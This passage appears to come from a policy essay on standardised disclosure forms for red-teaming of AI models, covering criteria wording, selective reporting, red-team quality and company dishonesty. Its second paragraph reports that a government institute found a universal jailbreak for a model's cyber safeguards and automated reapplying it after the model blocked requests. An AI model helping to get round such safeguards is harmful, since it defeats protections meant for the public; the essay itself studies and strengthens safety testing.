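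More precise questions can prevent some of this, which is why McCaslin and colleagues removed vague prompts from STREAM. They also had five people score two reports using a draft, then reworded the criteria that those people had interpreted differently. The short form would need a similar trial. To discourage selective reporting, developers should list every campaign they started, including unfinished ones. They could also register their definition of failure with an outside body before the test, which is harder to do if they first receive the form in the final week.

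Reporting a red team's record against earlier safeguards makes it somewhat harder to hide a weak team, since one that had never broken a safeguard would have to say so. The attackers' tools also matter. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, then used a coding agent to build software that reapplied it across a conversation, even after the model had blocked a request. Equally skilled people without that software might have found the same jailbreak but underestimated how much damage it could do.

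A developer could truthfully complete every field of the disclosure form even if its model had weak safeguards. Timm and colleagues propose a separate minimum standard for safeguards, under which a model must have reasonable, up-to-date protection against a chosen set of readily available jailbreaks. They found that several frontier models didn't meet it.

The form also can't stop a company from lying. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests on its diesel cars. Better paperwork alone would not have exposed that. An auditor with the transcripts and invoices could catch invented hours fairly easily. But if a company honestly reported 320 hours by a team it knew to be mediocre, the auditor would probably have to hire a better team and attack the model again to find out.
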